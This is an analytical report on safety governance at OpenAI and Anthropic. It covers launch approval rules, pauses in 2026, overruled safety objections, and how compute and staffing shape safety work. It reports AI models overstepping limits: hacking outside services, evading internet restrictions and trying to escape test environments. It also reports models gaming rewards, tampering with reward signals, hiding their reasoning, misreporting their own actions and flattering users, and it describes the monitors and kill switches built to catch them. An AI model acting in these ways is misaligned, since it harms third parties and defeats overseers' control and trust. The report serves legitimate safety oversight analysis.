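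In July Anthropic also narrowed access to its full Risk Report, which all staff with regular clearance were previously supposed to receive. The company now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal cuts, because some information is both important to the assessment and highly sensitive. Two hundred readers are still far more than attend a launch meeting, but a researcher who isn't among them may not know that her version leaves out a test she would have questioned.

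### When the argument is about rivals

Sometimes a company argues that its model is dangerous but poses little marginal risk, meaning it adds little to the risk other developers' models already impose. For example, if two competitors already sell systems that are just as useful to hackers, a third may change almost nothing.

Under Anthropic's policy, if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must also explicitly approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies even partly on a marginal risk argument, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

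The extra approvals are in a sensible place, because the argument from marginal risk depends on guesses about other companies' systems and any company in a race can use it. But someone must judge whether marginal risk played a major or minor role in a decision. The RSO interprets the policy, so he could influence whether the decision goes up to the board and the trust or stays with him and the chief executive. The directors and trustees would see the report afterwards and could object to his classification, but the company might already have acted by then.

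OpenAI's rules instead limit when and how far it can lower its safeguards. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's approval rule has no close equivalent to that last condition, which sets a minimum level of protection. But OpenAI's framework adds no extra approver, so the SAG advises and the chief executive decides, as usual.

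The table sets the four procedures next to each other.

| Procedure | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block it | Who is told | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release | SAG | Chief executive or a designee | The board, by reversing the decision | SSC has access to the process; staff can request a summary | Partly: major new internal agents, and large-scale use of models with High hacking ability |
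| OpenAI: reinforcement learning (guidelines) | Safety case, with dissents | Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist | Any one of the three | Staff, through internal transparency measures | No |
| Anthropic: ordinary Risk Report | In-house experts, with colleagues' criticism | Chief executive and RSO | Either of the two | Board, LTBT and at least 200 staff | Partly: models with significantly greater risks than those already covered |
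| Anthropic: Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | In-house experts, with colleagues' criticism | Chief executive, RSO, board and LTBT | Any of the four | At least 200 staff, besides those who decide | As above |

### Other companies' rules

Most other developers' frameworks don't clearly assign all of these powers. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Most of the policies hedged important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". The researchers also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, so an employee at such a company who objects to a launch can't look up whose approval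 it needs.

The study used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. The researchers adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a percentage, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

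Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The researchers scored only what each company had written, so the numbers don't measure how safe the companies are, whether they kept their commitments, or how well they did the work. The researchers also judged a young industry by the standards of much older ones. Low marks for analysing risk may partly reflect science that nobody has done yet.

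Combining the companies' best governance practices would give a score of 75%, while the median was 20%, the widest gap of the four groups. Scientific limits don't excuse the low governance scores, because a company can appoint a risk officer without any breakthrough. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive in that role was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for a similar position. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, got 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received no credit in the study for a comparable post. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

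A company can score zero and still have senior safety staff. OpenAI does, but its framework leaves the decision to the chief executive. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, did score 90% for having a board committee on risk. On paper, then, OpenAI had strong oversight from its board, where a committee of directors could demand reports, but it had no risk officer who was close to the tests and had to approve a launch.

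Some of this has changed since the study. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, keeping the RSO and adding the Risk Reports. In April it gave the LTBT the right to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The study warned that companies which measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. Anthropic's new policy formally includes such comparisons, though it also makes the board and the LTBT accountable for them.

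OpenAI's training veto partly fills the gap in the middle, but only for reinforcement learning. The Frontier Governance Framework added another set of directors, those of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee the most serious risks for the purposes of European law. They are even further from the tests than OpenAI's existing directors.

### One test result under both sets of rules

These differences would matter in the invented case from earlier, where the launch is set for next Thursday. The researcher wants two weeks to find out why the model hid its actions in six test runs, while the head of the training team blames an oddly worded instruction.

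At OpenAI, if the model has also reached the High threshold for hacking, the Safeguards Report has to show that the protections would hold against a model that tries to undermine them. The six runs are relevant to that, and the SAG might well ask for further tests. Its request goes to the chief executive, who can allow the two weeks or launch on Thursday. If the SAG is still arguing on Wednesday night, the chief executive can decide without it. Everyone involved knows about the researcher's objection, but no one has to act on it unless the board steps in.

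If the model is below every threshold, the framework doesn't call for those safeguards, so her finding has to influence decisions elsewhere, most likely in the safety reviews between stages. Those reviews exist partly for faults like this one, which may make a model untrustworthy without making it usable as a weapon.

If the model had done the same thing during reinforcement learning, the September guidelines would have allowed the head of safety to refuse to let the run continue. She wouldn't have needed to convince the chief scientist, and nobody would have had to prove that the odd instruction hadn't caused the behavior.

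At Anthropic the researcher has no veto either. If the RSO agrees with her objection and withholds approval, the launch won't happen on Thursday, but it can go ahead if the RSO sides with the training team. If she wrote her criticism as part of the internal feedback on a Risk Report, the directors and trustees will receive it even though both decision-makers rejected it, and they may ask why. OpenAI's SSC could get the same information by demanding it, but someone on the committee would have to know there was something to ask about.

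The past month's use of the model by 3,000 employees is a problem under both sets of rules. OpenAI should have had safeguards against misbehaviour in place before such wide use if the model was High on hacking. Anthropic should have included the model in its reporting if it posed significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Each duty depends on a judgement that someone had to make before the researcher ran her test. Her six runs might show that the judgement was wrong, but neither company's rules let her switch the model off while others reconsider it.

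Now suppose Anthropic's training team offers another argument, that rival models also tamper with their logs, so one more will hardly matter. If that becomes a major reason for going ahead, the board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report. In the invented case, the board doesn't meet for three weeks. Unless somebody calls the directors together sooner, getting approval for the Thursday launch will take longer than running the researcher's tests would have.

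## When have safety findings stopped a model, and when were they overruled?

In 2026, safety findings delayed work at OpenAI and Anthropic by three days to about a month, compared with the two weeks that the researcher in the invented case wanted. Most of the work then resumed, but OpenAI cancelled one release. The known cases in which a company went ahead despite doubts are mostly older, and several were reported by former employees and journalists.

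### Stops after something went wrong

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in, and the next day investigators linked the alarm to the break-in.

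According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could restart. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, while smaller runs and tests continued.

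By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. It announced this on 7 August and at the same time paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI hasn't said who ordered the August pause. Altman defended it publicly, and Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, said teams couldn't proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

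OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It gave a figure only for the new monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it checks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement about its hacking abilities. It limited the model at first to businesses to give them time to fix their own weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The finding therefore delayed the release and temporarily narrowed it.

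OpenAI might have stopped earlier. In late May one of its teams had seen agents (models working on tasks by themselves) leaving messages for each other on a message board and reaching the internet, both without permission. When staff opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand what the messages meant, as OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They closed the holes they had found, and the hacking tests resumed. Agents broke into Hugging Face within a week. Nobody had overruled the team that saw the first signs. Its finding hadn't reached the people who needed it, so the leaders wouldn't have known to use a veto.

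OpenAI had already paused one model that year. It had given some of its staff a model built to work alone for very long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed, including getting around restrictions to publish its work on a public website. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", the practice that David Robinson would criticise when he resigned. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the day its investigators realised that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

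The next stop tested the new arrangements. On 20 September a research model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped.

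If this alarm was serious enough to trigger the 30-minute rule OpenAI had announced a month earlier, the run should have ended within about 45 minutes. Part of the problem may have been uncertainty about who was supposed to act. In its August text, OpenAI expected the teams to do the pausing, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the pause as automatic. A reviewer who thought it was automatic could reasonably have acknowledged the alert and waited. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research job without relying on the job's own software.

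After the manual shutdown, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. OpenAI stopped a wide range of work for almost as long as it had in the summer, although the September model seems to have done little or no damage. The company had become more willing to pause work, but it was still slow to stop the run that caused the problem.

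Anthropic also paused work after incidents. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests by an outside evaluator. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring.

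When Anthropic concluded on 14 August that its most capable models needed no pause, the suspension of some environments had probably already begun. The two decisions are compatible, since suspending some environments is not the same as pausing a model. But an outsider reading the August statement would have guessed wrongly about what was happening in Anthropic's training runs.

### Stops before any known harm

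Anthropic's earlier stops in 2026 are more encouraging, because staff acted on odd behaviour before it hurt anyone. In February they noticed that Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to pile up disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, or cheating to earn rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved version from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments that had caused it.

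By spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than staff could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model for its written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April the company began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it used for real models. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for faults and returned them to use only once they were fixed. It didn't stop training altogether, but teams couldn't add new material while others rebuilt the system. In the same period it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features.

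Anthropic later tested what such faults could do. It trained a model on 80 real environments that had allowed cheating in at least one training run or had looked exploitable to staff reviewers. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the hacking simulations. These results support the decision to spend a month cleaning up. But because the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, it can't show how badly an ordinary run would have turned out without the freeze.

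The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of safety staff keeping a finished model from the public. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026, but the company's researchers raised concerns during internal testing. On 28 September, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse at staying within its authorised scope, because it pressed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

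Jain described a trade-off behind the second fault. A model that stops to ask at every obstacle is safe but lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. She didn't say how large either decline was. "The company" made the decision, so it isn't clear whether she could have stopped the launch against the chief executive's wishes, though under OpenAI's written release rules she could not have.

OpenAI gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference, where it had announced new models in the past. It hoped to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning, according to the Journal's report as quoted by thezvi, so the loss was smaller than "scrapped" suggests. Thezvi also notes that Altman said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users.

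Altman's remark limits what we can conclude from the case. People don't want to pay for an assistant that lies about its work and uses tools without permission, so the safety and product teams had similar reasons to hold the model back. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will drop a model that fails its safety tests and would also disappoint customers, but not whether it would drop one that customers loved. OpenAI had handled that choice badly the year before.

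In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first openly downloadable language model in years, shortly before its planned launch, to run more safety tests. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the company's permission. OpenAI released the model in August.

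### Objections that lost, and reviews that came too late

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, and made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and then explained what had gone wrong in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

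OpenAI's automated tests had gone well, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The people in charge gave more weight to the favourable results than to a concern nobody could quantify, and they launched the model. OpenAI wrote that "this was the wrong call".

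The user trial was a poor test for flattery, because people often enjoy it. The update had also added a reward for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up, so both the training and the trial favoured a model that pleased people. The testers were among the few people in the process who weren't measuring whether users liked the model.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It kept at least part of that promise about seventeen months later, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over deception. But Jain had test results showing a decline, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company would now block a launch on an impression alone, which was all the GPT-4o testers had.

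Staff well below the executive level also overrule safety warnings. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer as a result. Each dismissal was probably a minor decision by a reviewer with many warnings to clear. Together, the dismissals may have mattered as much as a bad launch decision, because Anthropic suspects that such flaws in training environments contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

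The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set the date for the original release of GPT-4o, in May 2024, and that staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. One unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The Post didn't report that leaders had ignored a danger found in the tests, but hurried tests may find fewer dangers, so leaders may have had no finding to overrule.

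Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of their most powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to prevent a wider release once it found out.

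Microsoft first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft said the board later gave its approval. Kokotajlo heard the story second-hand, but Microsoft's correction supports his main point. Microsoft probably wouldn't have corrected its denial if a former employee hadn't spoken out and a reporter hadn't pressed the company.

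### Incident, threshold or judgement?

The known stops had different triggers.

| Stop | What triggered it | Before or after harm | Result | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open model, July 2025 | Altman's judgement | Before | Release postponed to August | The Hans India, quoting Altman |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Staff noticed reward hacking | Before | Three days of training discarded | Anthropic |
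| Anthropic's environments, April 2026 | Faults that outpaced reviewers | Before | Changes frozen for about a month | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Incidents in internal use | After unwanted actions | Access withdrawn, then partly restored | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | An incident and a possible threshold | After | Two weeks; largest run held longer | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training, summer 2026 | Incidents in outside tests | After | Several weeks; some environments longer | Anthropic |
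| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | An incident | After a breach, with no known damage | 11 days | IT之家, citing OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Judgement based on alignment tests | Before | Release cancelled | Mint, quoting Jain |

Only one of these eight stops involved a threshold, even though the safety frameworks rely heavily on them, and a break-in had already happened by then. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for abilities such as hacking but none for dishonesty. Jain and her colleagues therefore judged GPT-6.1 Astra against an internal standard that outsiders can't look up.

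Incidents led to the broadest stops. After a break-in, an executive who wants to pause several teams doesn't have to persuade anybody that the danger is real. Before one, someone arguing for a delay has only test results and a forecast, and most stops based on such evidence affected a single model. Anthropic's April freeze is the main exception, and it may be the best example here of a company giving up a lot to prevent trouble. But it didn't prevent the July incidents, which took place in an outside evaluator's environment that the clean-up hadn't covered.

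Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, welcomed the summer's pauses and added "Next time let's do it proactively", as quoted by Nolan. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His criticism also applies to restarting, because in August OpenAI was still gathering evidence that its largest run would be safe to start but hadn't published a standard that the evidence had to meet.

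### Why the cases give no rate

Decisions to stop a model and decisions to overrule safety staff become public in different ways, so comparing the number of known cases of each would be almost useless for working out how often safety staff win.

Suppose staff at one company raise 40 serious objections in a year, and executives accept 10 and reject 30. The company announces eight of the accepted objections, and two of the rejected ones leak. Outsiders see safety staff winning eight of 10 disputes, when they actually won 10 of 40. At another company, executives accept 30 objections and reject 10. The company announces only three of the accepted ones because it considers most of them too routine, while former employees tell reporters about six of the rejected ones. Outsiders see staff winning three of nine disputes, when they actually won 30 of 40.

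The evidence from 2024 is like the second company's, since it came largely from leaks and former employees. The evidence from 2026 is more like the first's. OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of the stops themselves, while both were preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Nolan observes, seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously. A pause can also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Some of the apparent improvement since 2024 is probably real, because holding back a large training run is expensive, whatever the publicity is worth. But some of it may come from the fact that the companies themselves are now the main source.

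Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily published embarrassing mistakes. Anthropic disclosed that its reviewers had dismissed valid warnings, and OpenAI disclosed that its leaders had missed what a team saw in May. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi took Anthropic's disclosure of its mistakes as a moderately good sign, presuming that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't check that presumption by reading what the company chose to publish.

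The known cases are also skewed toward objections that proved correct. The doubts about GPT-4o's 2025 update became famous because the testers were right. Testers must also have had misgivings about models that then caused no trouble, but companies rarely write post-mortems about those. Overruling an objection may be a sound decision, so even a complete count of overrulings wouldn't show how many were mistakes.

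Someone inside OpenAI could probably count these cases more accurately than an outsider, because the company's records should show how often its leadership went against the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Those records would still leave out the observation from May, which never reached the people who needed it, and any objection that an employee dropped because she expected to lose.

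## How can executives strengthen or weaken safety work without overruling anyone?

A count of overruled objections would also leave out earlier decisions that determine how many objections staff can raise. Executives decide how much computing power and how many people safety work gets, who leads the safety staff, whom they report to, and how long they have to test a model. These decisions overrule no one, and most of them look like ordinary management. Yet the researcher in the invented case found her six bad runs only because someone had given her enough computing power for 400. If a model hides its actions in 1.5% of runs, there is a 47% chance that it won't do so in any of 50 runs, so with computing power for only 50, she might well have had nothing to object to.

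### Computing power and people

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team a large share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a half-dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. It got far less through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips between reviews. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026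 that the team had received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The promise also covered only computing power secured by July 2023, though it is easy to misread as a fifth of everything OpenAI would ever have. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units at that point and 200 a year later. At 5% a year, the team was due five units, or 2.5% of the new total. A team getting 1% or 2% would still have been short on that reading, but by much less than the 20% figure suggests. The vagueness helped the people who controlled the budget, because the team couldn't point to a quarter in which OpenAI had clearly broken its word.

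Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse from then on, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes Leike as writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership "about the company's core priorities for quite some time". He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

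Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing the models then under development much more than theories about controlling future ones. The choice was defensible, but it changed what safety staff could discover. Testing finds the current model's faults but does little to prepare for a successor that can recognize the tests. By November 2026 Pachocki was asking the industry to stop at a limit until somebody found a better way to monitor models, which suggests that OpenAI would have benefited from more long-range research.

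Anthropic now publishes the share of its AI research computing power that goes to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, that share was about 6% overall and 12% within research carried out by AI itself, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. But one week is a small sample, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company.

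The overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is about a fifth, similar to the figure in the old promise, but it goes toward watching existing models, not toward research into controlling the next ones.

Outsiders know even less about headcount. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that xAI didn't answer and that the other three called the estimates too low but declined to give their own numbers.

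Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. People who have built training systems should be good at finding faults in them, and they aren't building the next model while they do this work.

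The effect of giving safety research more resources depends on where they come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later dangers. Taking the extra computing power from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one.

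Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower starting estimate. These numbers depend on how quickly safety research produces results, which is unknown. The advantage of providing computing power early is easier to believe, and it is a reason to reject any reading of OpenAI's promise that left most of the computing power for the fourth year. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, unless that research also makes models more capable.

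### Who the safety staff report to

When OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese in July 2026, chief research officer Mark Chen attributed the change to much faster model training and more frequent releases. He wrote to staff that the company therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also quotes him as wanting safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving. His departure followed the reorganisation, but that doesn't show he left because of it. Saachi Jain took over, at first as interim head.

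OpenAI had closed several other safety teams by then. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. He had left the company by August.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July and gave subjects such as biological risk and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI called this "streamlining" ahead of its stock market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. A spokesperson then told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness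 team*, that the company had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In both accounts, senior people divide the work by subject.

Executives can strengthen safety work by making sure someone combines what different specialists learn. The attack on Hugging Face required both hacking skill and a willingness to ignore restrictions. A hacking specialist might have studied the skill and an alignment researcher the disobedience, without either seeing how dangerous the combination was. Jain could see it if all of these specialists report to her and she has the time and staff to look.

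Some good evidence supports integration. Anthropic's staff noticed Mythos Preview's strange notes to a reviewer while the model was still in training, so correcting the problem took only three days of work. A safety team that first examines a model just before launch can ask for more safeguards or a delay, but by then retraining may mean repeating months of work. OpenAI's failure in May 2026, when one team's discovery of the message board didn't reach the leaders who needed it, also shows the danger of keeping knowledge in separate teams. The July reorganisation came too late to affect that failure.

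In 2024, OpenAI moved its Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes welcomed the move in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but conceded that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Critics of a similar move in 2026 say that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to block a product.

Another problem with the merger is that Altman may never hear about some disagreements. If Jain wants a two-week delay and a research manager doesn't, Glaese can settle the matter herself. She may settle it well, but two executives of equal rank would probably have had to bring it to him. The Safety Advisory Group still advises him directly, though only on the questions that reach it.

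NASA, the American space agency, had trouble with both integrating and separating its safety staff. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, a presidential commission led by William Rogers examined the reporting lines of NASA's safety engineers. It found that at two of the main shuttle centres, these engineers worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. In a teleconference the night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the booster rockets argued against flying in the cold, but nobody had invited a safety engineer. The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one.

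Seventeen years later the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way home, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's safety staff still lacked real independence, partly because they depended on the shuttle programme for money. But it also found that the engineers who analysed the safety of the whole system were too far from mainstream engineering to influence the design. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for the schedule or the budget.

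NASA's second accident suggests that a direct line to the top does little good if the people under scrutiny control the money. The comparison is imperfect, because an engineer can inspect a rocket seal without having made it, while much of AI safety work consists of training the model to behave, which someone inside research has to do. The people who judge whether the training worked could still report elsewhere and have their own budget. At OpenAI, both groups now report to Glaese.

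Anthropic told Mint that safety was "not siloed into one function", and Google DeepMind said a large team across the company contributed to it. Neither told Mint which executive settles disputes between safety and research. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers described a single safety organisation under Anca Dragan that included both the team studying the most extreme risks and the team training Gemini, Google's main model, to behave safely. Anthropic may integrate safety with research as much as OpenAI does, but its Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve a Risk Report, so one safety official has a formal say without having to persuade a research manager.

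### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Its sources said that testers had had six months with GPT-4, while some had less than a week with the forthcoming o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that talk of reduced testing wasn't very fair.

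A short testing schedule does the most damage to the slow investigations needed to confirm a suspicion. A company with enough chips can still run 400 simulated office jobs overnight, and automation has probably made some of the old waiting unnecessary. But people need time to understand a strange result. They have to read the logs, repeat the job without any oddly worded instruction, and perhaps retrain the model to see whether the behaviour goes away. Outside experts trying to draw out a dangerous ability also learn from their failed attempts, so their tenth day may be more productive than their first.

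A tight schedule also weakens what safety staff can insist on. If the researcher in the invented case doesn't get her two weeks, she goes into Monday's meeting with an odd result she can't explain, and the head of the training team can truthfully say that nobody has confirmed a fault. The chief executive then has no finding to reject, because the researcher didn't have time to produce one.

A company can protect testing time by setting it in advance. Mathur reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. The wait applies even if nobody has found a fault, and staff may use the model for safety and security work during that time once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, and Amodei said that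 no incident prompted the delay. Fourteen days is far less than GPT-4's testers had, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some faults would take longer to appear.

### Appointments

Safety staff can also lose influence when their leader changes. Aleksander Mądry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on a team developing healthcare applications. Each had led the team for less than a year, and OpenAI did not publicly announce either change at the time. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

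When Candela left, OpenAI said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, under Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over governance. The company hired a new head of preparedness in early 2026, who was still there in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. By the end of July, the company had again divided the preparedness work among senior staff. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal also left that month.

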